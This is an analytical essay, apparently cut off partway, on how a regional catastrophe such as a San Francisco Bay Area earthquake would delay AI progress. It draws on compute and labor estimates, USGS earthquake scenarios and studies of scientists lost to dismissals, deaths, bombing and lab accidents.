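# How Fragile AI Progress Is to a Regional Catastrophe

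## The argument and what AI progress depends on

A regional catastrophe is a disaster, natural or deliberate, that wrecks one metropolitan area, island or region and leaves most of the world working. Artificial intelligence looks unusually exposed to one. The frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day, work from a few cities, run their models in a few very large data centers, and depend on chips that come mostly from one island. An earthquake, a blockade or a war in one of these places would surely slow them. It is much less clear how long the delay would be (how much later AI would reach a given capability than it otherwise would), or whether such an event could stop AI for good.

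Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) briefly discuss the loss of AI experts in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay they wrote for an AI forecasting contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They estimate a 0.4% chance that "transformative AGI", AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, will exist by 2043. They get this figure by multiplying ten conditional probabilities, including a 70% chance that war does not derail progress. In the section on war, they observe that AI expertise is concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that losing thousands of these experts to death, the draft or evacuation would plausibly set AI back by years. If an attacker had targeted the experts, the survivors might also be afraid to continue their work.

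Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI at the time, so this is an informed judgment, but it is still only a judgment. The passage doesn't include a count of the experts, a comparison with past losses of scientists, or an account of who would take over the work. The word "years" is also vague, since it could mean two or fifteen.

### The inputs to AI progress

AI progress depends first on researchers, because they find the methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the "compute multipliers" that researchers discover, which are better algorithms and architectures that get more out of the same compute. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, better software cuts the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold every year. Kaplan (2026),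 Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, though compute may still be the most important resource for research.

Those two statements fit together because researchers need computers to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it as a formula, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

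software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By this formula, a lab that suddenly lost half its research labor but kept all its computers would improve its software at about 68% of its previous speed. If it lost half its research compute but kept its people, it would run at about 73%. Losing 90% of the labor would reduce the speed to 28%. These numbers are rough, but they show why losing half the people need not halve progress. The formula counts labor in bulk, so it doesn't account for the few people who alone know how some part of a training run works, and it probably overestimates the remaining speed when nearly all the labor is lost.

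"Labor" here now includes AI as well as people. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit evaluator with unusual access to the company, found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, mostly because AI was doing part of the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires speeding up each researcher's work something like tenfold. Tadepalli thinks that growth in research compute explains more of the acceleration, and that AI explains less than half.

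The disagreement matters for the claim about lost experts, but it is not obvious whether it strengthens or weakens that claim. If AI multiplies each researcher's output by ten, each death means losing ten times as much work as it once did. But a newcomer with the same AI tools can take over far more of a dead colleague's job than was possible in 2023, provided the models and the data centers survive.

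Chips are the next input. The processors used to train frontier models come mainly from the Taiwanese factories of one company, TSMC. Those factories need tools and materials from specialist suppliers elsewhere, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that some of these suppliers make a critical component at a single site.

The chips then go into data centers. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The biggest US sites are far from the people who use them. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a San Francisco company, as a user of both Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world, and an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

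Data centers need a lot of power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the draw of all AI chips in January 2026 at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Electricity generation is less geographically concentrated than chip manufacturing, but each data center depends on its local grid, and a new one may wait years for a connection. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* ranks the time it takes to get power above energy prices and tax incentives as a factor in where data centers get built.

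Finally, AI progress depends on money. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta have their headquarters in the Bay Area. An earthquake there would not wipe out their cash, but it could frighten investors.

The inputs to AI progress are geographically concentrated, but in different places. A frontier lab may have its researchers in San Francisco, its chips in Indiana and its chip supplier in Taiwan. A regional catastrophe would hit one of these hard and mostly spare the others, but the others would be less useful until someone replaced what was lost.

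### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

Whether a catastrophe could do more than delay AI depends on what one expects AI to become. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave the best-known careful version of the argument for an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in AI capability once AI systems do the work of improving AI. He uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as capable as an average human, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" to mean one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion.

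1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, unless a defeater gets in the way at one of the steps.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will learn to emulate, and that evolution, which has no foresight, has already produced human intelligence once. For the second, he argues that people will probably be able to extend whatever method produces AI. For example, they can improve a learning algorithm that reaches human level. The third premise depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Each generation can then build a successor that is more intelligent by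 at least some fixed amount, and enough of these gains lead to AI++.

Chalmers chose generous time limits to be conservative. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is also roughly "within centuries". In 2010, he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He reasons that someone who has a capacity will use it if they want to enough and circumstances are reasonably favorable. Defeaters can therefore be motivational or situational. In a motivational defeater, people lose interest in building AI, or decide against it and prevent others from building it. In a situational defeater, circumstances such as disasters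 or shortages of resources prevent it. He thought motivational defeaters were more likely.

Chalmers's definition of a defeater excludes some things that would prevent an intelligence explosion, because otherwise the conclusion would be close to trivial. For example, diminishing returns, where a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after, would be a flaw in the argument itself. A regional catastrophe has no bearing on that flaw. It can enter the argument only as a situational defeater or by changing what people want.

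A regional catastrophe would be a small situational defeater compared with Chalmers's own examples, which are a nuclear war that sets back technology enormously and a global war or nanotechnological accident that stops technological progress entirely. The loss of the Bay Area or Taiwan would be horrific, but on a much smaller scale, and most of the world's universities, engineers and factories would remain.

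### Delay and defeat

A delay of *d* years falsifies the forecast "AI by year *T*" only if AI would otherwise have arrived in the last *d* years before *T*. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe that if transformative AGI comes by 2043, it will more likely than not come in the final five years. If so, a five-year delay would falsify the forecast in more than half of the cases in which it would otherwise have come true. If the possible arrival dates were instead spread evenly over twenty years, the same delay would falsify it in a quarter of those cases, and if they were spread evenly over two centuries, in one in forty.

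The passage about lost experts can therefore be right without refuting Chalmers's argument. He answered similar objections in *The Singularity: A Reply*. The engineer Igor Aleksander had argued from existing systems that human-level AI was far off. Chalmers allowed that this might count against AI within years, and perhaps within decades, but said it did little to count against AI within centuries. When others suggested that humanity may destroy itself first, he replied that he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be an intelligence explosion absent defeaters.

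A delay can make a forecast with a date false, and some of the dates are now very near. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That leaves little time for a catastrophe to strike first, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede in a note that anyone who expects transformative AGI within five or ten years should substantially reduce their estimates of derailment. But if a catastrophe did strike, even an eighteen-month delay would make a one-year forecast false, while a forecast of superintelligence by 2043 would easily survive it.

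A delay could still end AI progress if people decided against resuming it. An attack on the labs might leave governments unwilling to let anyone rebuild them, or a movement against AI might win during the years of rebuilding. The catastrophe would have prompted the decision, but the decision would be the lasting obstacle, and every country able to build AI would have to keep to it for a very long time.

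### Stock and flow

For compute, the length of a delay depends heavily on whether the catastrophe destroys installed AI chips or the means of making new ones. Production is growing so fast that nearly all installed computing power is recent. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If growth is steady at 2.5-fold and few chips wear out, about 60% of the world's AI compute is less than a year old.

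Suppose a disaster destroyed half of the world's installed AI chips, far more than any region outside the United States holds, but spared the factories. At that rate of growth, new chips would make up the loss in a little over five months. The world would start about nine months behind where it would have been, but only three months behind a year later, because each new year's output is much larger than what was lost. This estimate leaves out the time needed to build data centers for the replacement chips. The largest take up to two years from empty land to operation, so the true recovery would be slower. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a lab that lost its machines could bid for someone else's.

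Now suppose instead that every installed chip survives, but the factories make nothing for two years. Labs can keep training with the chips they have, but compute stays flat when it would otherwise have grown about sixfold. When the factories restart where they left off, the world stays two years behind on compute unless production then grows faster than it would have without the interruption. By contrast, if installed chips were lost but the factories survived, later production would fill the gap.

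Researchers disagree about how far AI would fall behind in the second case. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study the "time horizon" of AI models, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. It has grown exponentially since 2019, and so has compute. In their model, spending on compute also drives the discovery of better algorithms, and they derive that the time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute. If so, idle chip factories would eventually slow progress in algorithms as well as the growth of compute. But their model assumes that better software alone cannot set off an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, take that possibility seriously, because AI that speeds up AI research could build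 on its own improvements without waiting for more chips. If they are right, existing chips and the people who run them matter more than the supply of new ones, and losing the chip factories would make little difference once this process was under way.

The damage to AI progress from a catastrophe in any one place depends on what share of the world's researchers, chips or machines is there, what could plausibly destroy it, and how long a replacement would take. A high share alone does not make a place critical. The largest data center in the world, for example, may take a rich company less than two years to build.

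## AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area and the earthquake risk

An experienced researcher may take longer to replace than a data center, because some of what that person knows is not written down. The San Francisco Bay Area's AI researchers are therefore a possible weak point, and the region sits on several major earthquake faults.

### How much of AI is in the Bay Area

The Bay Area is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia, which is in Silicon Valley, at the southern end of the region. The big exception is Google's main AI lab, Google DeepMind, which is in London.

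A company's head office might hold nearly all of its researchers or only a few, but floor space gives a rough idea of how many people could work there. According to MEXC's *How the Top 10 AI Companies in San Francisco* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, OpenAI leased 486,600 square feet in the Mission Bay district in late 2023. Anthropic started with 230,000 square feet in the city and added 420,000 in early 2026. At 150 to 200 square feet per person, a common rule of thumb for offices, these spaces could hold about 5,700 to 7,600 people, though many of them would work in sales, policy or operations rather than research.

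Broader counts of workers make the Bay Area look less dominant. *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* (2026), by the property firm CBRE, used LinkedIn data to count 751,000 tech workers with AI skills in the United States and Canada. According to the website The State of AI, 98,699 of them (13%) are in the Bay Area and 67,949 are in New York. But the count may include people who build customer-service software for banks. About a fifth of New York's AI-skilled workers are in financial services, and few of them could take over a training run at OpenAI.

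The Bay Area's share rises as the category narrows. A 2024 count by the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported by GeekWire, placed 35% of US AI engineers in Silicon Valley, 23% in Seattle and 10% in New York. Job postings are even more concentrated. *AI Hiring Geography* (unitedideas, 2026) tallied roughly 4,900 openings at AI companies and found 48% in the Bay Area, 10% in New York, 6% in London and 12% remote. The tally is anonymous and probably misses most jobs in China, and openings show where companies want to add staff, not where their current staff work.

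Money is the AI resource most concentrated in the Bay Area. The region has received 80% of US venture funding for AI since 2020 (CBRE) and 60% of AI funding worldwide (HumanX, *60% of global AI funding is concentrated in the San Francisco Bay*, 2026). *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, by the investor Gil (2026), reports that companies within a one-hour radius there account for 91% of the market value of the world's private AI companies.

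These percentages are a poor guide to where the researchers are. If investors double their valuation of Anthropic, the Bay Area's share of market value goes up without anyone moving there. Much of the funding also pays for computers in other states. Gil's figure covers only private companies, so it leaves out Meta, Microsoft and Google, including Google's researchers in London. MEXC's article puts 42% of US AI firms in the Bay Area, but in such a count a startup with five employees counts as much as OpenAI.

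None of these measures counts researchers at the frontier labs. Two of the leading labs have their head offices in the Bay Area, so its share of American frontier researchers is probably above its 35% share of engineers, though probably well below 91%.

The concentration also seems to be increasing, even as the rest of the tech industry spreads out. The Next Web's *New York has more tech workers than San Francisco* reports that the Bay Area has lost 23,900 tech jobs since 2022, while New York has gained 30,640 and overtaken it. But 57% of the Bay Area's tech job listings are now for AI roles, according to The State of AI, and AI companies accounted for 58% of San Francisco's office leasing in the first half of 2026.

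### The odds of a large earthquake

The standard forecast, made by a working group and published by the US Geological Survey in *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016), gives a 72% chance that at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater will strike the region before 2043. It also gives a 51% chance of magnitude 7.0 or greater and a 20% chance of 7.5 or greater, according to *The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley* by the blogger elmerdata. The most likely source is the Hayward fault, which runs under Oakland and Berkeley on the east side of the bay. Together with the Rodgers Creek fault to its north, it has a 33% chance of producing an earthquake of at least 6.7. The San Andreas fault, which runs along the San Francisco Peninsula to the west, has a 22% chance.

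In 2026, USGS updated its earthquake probabilities for the Bay Area at the request of the *San Francisco Chronicle*. *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the Probability of a Quake* (Quarnstrom, 2026) reports a 74.1% chance of a major earthquake in the region over the next thirty years, with 34.3% for the Hayward and Rodgers Creek system and 25.5% for the San Andreas. The odds rose because another decade had passed without a major earthquake while stress kept building on the faults. *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) describes a worst case in which the Hayward and Rodgers Creek faults rupture together and produce a magnitude 7.4 earthquake.

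If the risk were the same every year, a 74.1% chance over thirty years would mean about 4.4% a year and 20% over five years. On the same assumption, the 2014 forecast for magnitude 7.0 or greater works out at about 2.4% a year and 11% over five years. A large earthquake is therefore unlikely to come before superintelligence if superintelligence arrives within a year or two, but more likely than not if it arrives in the 2050s.

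Magnitude 6.7 is also a low threshold for a regional catastrophe. The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, at magnitude 6.9, killed 63 people and brought down part of the Bay Bridge. It also interrupted the World Series in San Francisco, but play resumed in the same stadium ten days later.

### The HayWired scenario

USGS's *The HayWired Earthquake Scenario*, published in 2018, describes in unusual detail the effects of a magnitude 7.0 earthquake that starts beneath Oakland at 4:18 on a Wednesday afternoon and ruptures the Hayward fault for 52 miles. In some places, the two sides of the fault move more than six feet past each other. The shaking is most violent in the East Bay cities from Richmond to Fremont. Aftershocks continue for two years, and the largest, of magnitude 6.4, strikes Santa Clara County near San Jose.

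USGS estimates that damage to buildings would kill 800 people and injure 18,000. More than 2,500 people could need rescue from collapsed buildings and more than 22,000 from stalled elevators. More than 400 fires could start, too many for the region's fire crews, who would also be short of water. The fires could burn floor space equal to that of 52,000 houses and kill hundreds of people in addition to the 800.

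Far more people would lose their homes, at least for a time. Building damage alone could displace 77,000 households, and fires and utility outages could raise the total to as many as 152,000 households, or about 411,000 people. A later analysis also included people whose homes survive but whose neighborhoods are too damaged to live in. Wein (2021), in *Overview of the HayWired Scenario Societal-Consequences Volume*, puts the number at risk of displacement at between 720,000 and 1.45 million, up to a fifth of the region's population.

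Utilities would come back at very different speeds. Residents of the East Bay could be without water for six weeks on average, and some of them for six months. USGS's *The HayWired Earthquake Scenario* (2021), a follow-up on the social consequences, gives these repair times for the region:

| Service | Time to restore |
| --- | --- |
| Phone and internet | days to weeks |
| Electric power | weeks |
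| Gas, water and highway bridges | months |
| Some East Bay stations of BART, the regional rail system | years |

Phone and internet service would be the worst hit at first, mostly because the power would be out. Hundreds of fiber-optic cables also cross the Hayward fault. Researchers at AI labs run their experiments on machines in other states. Those machines would be undamaged, but many of the researchers might be unable to connect to them for some days.

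Offices could be out of use for much longer than the internet. Building codes are designed to keep people alive, and a building that meets the code may still be unusable after an earthquake. USGS estimates that if every building in the region met the current code, 0.4% could collapse, 5% could be unsafe to enter and 19% could have restricted use. A lab in a modern building would thus have perhaps a one in four chance of losing some or all use of it. In downtown San Francisco and Oakland, older steel-frame office towers could stay closed for up to ten months.

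Wein reports that the region would lose almost half a million jobs in the first year and that its economy would take five to ten years to recover, or longer if major employers chose to expand elsewhere. Such a move could well be good for AI progress, though. If Anthropic reopened in Seattle, the Bay Area would lose the jobs and taxes, but the research would continue.

### A San Andreas earthquake would be worse for the labs

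HayWired, an earthquake on the Hayward fault, is the best-studied scenario for the region, but it is not the worst one for AI. San Francisco and Silicon Valley are across the bay from the Hayward fault and on the same side as the San Andreas.

Chung (2025), then an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared the two faults in *Labor market risks of a magnitude 7.2 earthquake*. The paper places the region's employers on USGS maps of the shaking that a magnitude 7.2 earthquake on each fault would cause. Such an earthquake releases about twice the energy of the one in HayWired. The employment data are from early 2022 and cover 3.9 million jobs in nine counties.

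| | Hayward | San Andreas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of magnitude 6.7 or more in 30 years (2026 estimate) | 34.3% (with Rodgers Creek) | 25.5% |
| Jobs in areas of very strong or worse shaking | 44.7% | 61.9% |
| Wages in those areas | 54.1% | 75.5% |
| Jobs in areas of severe or worse shaking | 8.8% | 13.7% |
| Wages in areas of severe or worse shaking | 5.2% | 17.0% |

A Hayward earthquake would expose 1.75 million jobs, which pay $72 billion a quarter, to at least very strong shaking. By the same percentages, a San Andreas earthquake would expose about 2.4 million jobs, which pay $100 billion a quarter.

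The workplaces that a Hayward fault earthquake would shake severely have 8.8% of the region's jobs but only 5.2% of its wages, so they pay less than the regional average. Those that a San Andreas earthquake would shake severely pay more than average, and their total wages are more than three times as high. AI researchers are among the best-paid workers in the region, which suggests that a San Andreas earthquake would hit more of their offices than a Hayward earthquake would.

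Exposure to "very strong" shaking does not always lead to loss, because such shaking does negligible damage to well-designed buildings and considerable damage to badly built ones. Chung also warns that the method counts remote workers at their employer's address even if they live elsewhere, which probably exaggerates the damage to tech companies in particular. But it leaves out people who cannot work because they are grieving, and companies that stop because a supplier has stopped.

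### How many researchers would die

Suppose that 10,000 AI researchers work in the Bay Area, and that they would die in the HayWired earthquake scenario at the same rate as everyone else. The scenario has 800 deaths from building damage in a population of a little over 7 million, or about 0.011%. At that rate, about one of the researchers would die, or about two if fires killed another 800 people.

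The same method gives an estimate of about 26 researchers injured and about 590 forced to leave their homes. Using Wein's broader estimate of displacement, 1,000 to 2,100 would be at risk of having to leave.

Researchers are not spread evenly over the region, so the average could be misleading. Most of their offices are away from the worst of the HayWired shaking, which lowers their risk, but in a San Andreas earthquake those locations would raise it. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake, on the San Andreas, gives a very pessimistic upper figure. The earthquake and the three days of fire that followed killed more than 3,000 people, when the city had a population of about 400,000. That is a death rate of about 0.75%, in a city with far more dangerous buildings than today's. At that rate, 75 of the 10,000 researchers would die and more than 99% would survive.

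The average also obscures the risk that a single crowded building collapses. Wein notes that older or irregular tall buildings can collapse. If a tower with 500 researchers inside did, it could cripple one lab and kill people nobody could quickly replace, but the field would still have 95% of its Bay Area researchers.

An earthquake is therefore very unlikely to kill enough researchers to cause the loss of thousands of experts that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe. Killing half of the 10,000 would take a death rate more than 4,000 times that of HayWired. A nuclear detonation could kill that many, and a deliberate attack on the labs' staff might too. But even a nuclear weapon over downtown San Francisco might not kill most of the region's AI researchers, because Google's headquarters in Mountain View is about 30 miles away. Fallout could still reach Mountain View, and the survivors would have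 good reason to leave.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also counted evacuation as a way to lose experts. An earthquake comes closer to their scenario in this respect, because it could force a thousand or more researchers out of their homes. But evacuated researchers can go back to work, so the loss depends on how soon they do.

### Working away from the office

The closest thing to a test of how AI research would fare in a regional disaster was the COVID-19 pandemic. Bay Area counties ordered residents to stay at home in March 2020, and many tech companies kept their offices closed well into 2021, but AI research continued. OpenAI released DALL·E, which made images from written descriptions, in January 2021, and Codex, an early model for writing computer code, later that year. Former OpenAI employees also founded Anthropic in 2021, during the closures.

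This is good evidence that a lab can do frontier research for a year without its building, though nobody knows how much faster the work would have gone in person. Research on clusters suggests that inventors are more productive near one another, and the labs' large leases since then suggest that their managers agree.

Remote work would reduce the harm from disrupted commutes, one of the biggest problems in the HayWired scenario. USGS found that on the Peninsula and in the South Bay, disrupted commutes would cause more job losses than damaged buildings would, but its analysis assumed less remote work than people did during the pandemic. A researcher in Palo Alto with power, an internet connection and an intact home could work without commuting.

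When offices closed in 2020, people still had homes, electricity and working networks. After a damaging earthquake, many would lack at least one of these. USGS warns that the work-from-home measures that served people well in the pandemic may be much harder to carry out amid extensive physical damage and utility outages. Researchers looking for drinking water or somewhere for their families to sleep would get little work done, however good their company's software is.

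An earthquake would be easier to work around than the pandemic in one respect, because it would damage only one region. In 2020, labs had no unaffected city to move their staff to. After an earthquake, a lab with plenty of cash could fly employees and their families to Seattle, New York or London and rent space there. Some would refuse to go because of their children's schools, injured relatives or a damaged house they could not leave. Even so, a large part of the staff could probably be back at work within weeks, well before the East Bay had running water again.

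The formula Tadepalli uses for software progress gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose a Bay Area lab keeps all its computing power but has only a tenth of its research labor in the first month after the earthquake and half in the next two. Its software would then improve at about 28% of the normal speed for the first month and 68% for the next two. By the end of the third month, the lab would be about six weeks behind. The delay could be shorter because AI agents running in Tennessee or Indiana would still have power, or longer if the few people who can fix a failing training run were unable to work.

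## What past losses of scientists and laboratories did to research

The estimate of a six-week delay assumes that nearly all of a lab's researchers survive and return to work. The delay would be much longer if many of them died or left the field, or if the lab lost something money could not replace. Scientists have suffered both kinds of loss before, and economists have tracked their research afterward, in one case for almost fifty years.

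### People and buildings

German universities lost many scientists from 1933 on, when the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" academics, and many science buildings to Allied bombing between 1942 and 1945. Some departments lost mainly people and others mainly buildings, so the economist Waldinger (2016) could compare the effects of the two kinds of loss in *Bombs, brains, and science*.

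Waldinger's 2012 draft of the paper covers all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German and Austrian universities at seven dates between 1926 and 1980, and counts their papers in top journals. By 1940, the universities had dismissed 15% of their physicists, 14% of their chemists and 19% of their mathematicians. Those dismissed included eleven current or future Nobel laureates. The dismissed physicists were unusually good, and their papers accounted for 64% of the citations to physics that the universities had published before 1933.

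The dismissals also varied widely across departments. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians but none of its physicists. This variation let Waldinger compare departments that lost many people with departments that lost few. He could also compare heavily bombed departments with those that were bombed less.

| | Dismissed scientists | Bombed buildings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial effect of losing 10% on a department's output | −0.21 standard deviations | −0.05 standard deviations |
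| Recovery | none by 1980 | by 1961 |
| Top-journal papers that affected departments lost | 9,576 (33.5%), 1933–1980 | 1,028 (5.7%), 1944–1980 |

(A standard deviation measures how widely the departments' output is spread.) Losing a tenth of the people thus did about four times as much damage at first as losing a tenth of the buildings, and the damage from losing people lasted. The bombed departments may have recovered well before 1961, because the data has no dates between 1950 and 1961. By 1970 they were slightly ahead of the others, perhaps because they had rebuilt with newer equipment, though that lead is statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

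The dismissed scientists had produced 1,181 papers, but the dismissals reduced their departments' output by about eight times that number. This was partly because the departments had fewer staff, and partly because they hired weaker scientists from then on, especially if they had lost their best ones. Losing a scientist in the top 5% lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for losing any scientist.

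This is worrying evidence for an AI lab but less so for AI as a whole, because Waldinger measured the output of departments, not the progress of physics. Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated, and most of those found posts at foreign universities. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who lost his post in Berlin in 1933, went on to work on the American atomic bomb. If a fifth of Anthropic's researchers left for OpenAI, Anthropic might suffer for years while AI progress hardly slowed, but if those researchers died, the whole field would lose them.

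An AI lab would probably also find it easier to replace lost staff than German universities did under the Nazis and in a country ruined by war. Waldinger's comparison between departments can't correct for that difficulty, because all the departments faced it.

A Bay Area earthquake would probably kill very few researchers, so it would resemble the bombing much more than the dismissals. But even losing equipment can do permanent harm if a scientist cannot replace it.

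Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied about a hundred fires, natural disasters, crimes and other incidents at research institutions in Europe and North America. They excluded events with human casualties and compared 244 lab heads who had lost equipment or materials with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. The affected lab heads published 16% fewer papers afterward and had not caught up after twenty years. Their output of papers in the top 5% for quality fell about twice as much as their output in the bottom half.

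The harm depended on what scientists lost. Lab heads who lost only generic equipment, the kind suppliers sell, published less for two years at most. The decline lasted when scientists lost things they had made for their own research. In January 2002, for example, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz destroyed genetic strains in two laboratories that did cancer-related research. One of the scientists said the strains had taken 14 years to develop and could take as long to replace.

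Baruffaldi and Gaessler also followed 348 lab heads whose departments had an accident that spared their own labs. Disruption by itself had little effect on these scientists, whose output hardly changed. The results are compatible with Waldinger's, because a department can renovate its labs or replace a scientist who never recovers.

An AI lab's equivalent of the genetic strains is its code, training data, experiment records and model weights. Unlike genetic strains, these are all files, so engineers can keep identical copies in another state. If a lab's office tower in San Francisco collapsed while empty, the lab would lose mostly generic equipment such as desks and laptops.

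### Who takes over the work

When scientists die, the harm to their field depends on how well others carry on without them. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. They identified 5,267 medical school faculty who had coauthored papers with these scientists, and matched nearly all of them with similar researchers whose eminent coauthors had lived.

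The surviving coauthors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. A superstar had 47 such coauthors on average, so their combined loss was about as large as if two to four of them had stopped working.

The decline was steepest among coauthors who worked on topics similar to the superstar's, and Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. Grief is an unlikely explanation, because the decline grew over time and became statistically significant only after three or four years. Interrupted projects also explain little of it, because the coauthors had last published with the superstar, on average, more than nine years before the death.

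When eminent life scientists died, their subfields fared better than their collaborators. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They used software that groups papers by subject to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 subfields whose eminent scientists had lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the death, so the total rose by about 5%, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

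The extra papers came mostly from scientists in other fields, not from the dead scientist's competitors, and an unusually large share of these papers became highly cited. The outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist.

AI might benefit in the same way if a few famous researchers were holding back better ideas, but outsiders would find it much harder to enter the field. Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their results to "big science", where equipment is so expensive that only one team or a handful make up the field. Frontier AI is now like that. A biologist can move into a neighboring subfield with the laboratory she already has, while an outsider with a new idea for training frontier models needs access to a very large data center. But after a catastrophe in the Bay Area, the labs would still own or rent those data centers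 and would have strong reason to offer them to capable newcomers.

The number of deaths matters too. These scientists died one at a time, and nearly everyone else who knew their subject survived. A disaster that killed thousands of AI researchers would also kill many of the people best placed to succeed them, so the German dismissals are a better guide to its effects than the death of a single star scientist.

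AI labs often lose prominent people to each other, and they have coped well. Anthropic's founders included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and Tom Brown, the first author of the paper on its language model GPT-3. OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4, so the departing group took a little over two years to build a competing lab. In 2024, OpenAI lost its chief scientist, its chief technology officer and another co-founder, but also released o1, its first reasoning model.

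Those departures involved a small part of the staff, and the people who left were still alive and working on AI. They do suggest that no single person is indispensable to a frontier lab. Every researcher who changes jobs also takes some know-how along. But many of these moves are between San Francisco companies, so they protect AI progress against the failure of a company better than against the loss of the city.

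### If the researchers scatter

A catastrophe could also leave the researchers alive but spread them over a dozen cities. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, used data on 109,846 inventors to measure what they gain from working near others in their field. The ten largest computer science clusters contain 69% of the field's US inventors. When inventors move to a city with a large cluster in their field, they produce more and better patents.

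The gain from working in a larger cluster is modest. In a 2019 working version of the paper, Moretti estimated that an inventor's patent output scales with cluster size to the power of about 0.066. By that estimate, moving to a cluster half as large reduces an inventor's output by nearly 5%, and moving to one a tenth as large reduces it by about 14%. A move from Silicon Valley to Seattle, which has about two-thirds as many AI engineers, would reduce it by about 3%.

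The same version of the paper also describes how the decline of the camera company Kodak after 1996 shrank the high-tech cluster in Rochester, New York, by about half. Inventors at other companies in Rochester became about a fifth less productive compared with inventors elsewhere. That loss is several times what the general estimate predicts, perhaps because a city in long decline also loses investors, suppliers and its most mobile people.

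If scattering a lab's researchers cut their productivity by a fifth, as in Rochester, the lab's software would improve about 12% more slowly, according to the formula Tadepalli uses. After a year, the lab would be about six weeks behind. The loss could well be smaller, because Moretti's patents date from before 2008, when working together from different cities was harder than it is now.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

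Some of what scientists know never gets into a patent, a paper or a computer file. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the best-known argument that a technology can be lost because of this. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes its definitions. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so documents alone can't pass it on. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the usual example.

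MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as physics. If every country stopped designing them, and the designers died without training anyone, the skill would be lost even though the textbooks survived. Anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original invention again, so nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense".

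The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarizes the evidence, which is largely historical. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought its task was too simple, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

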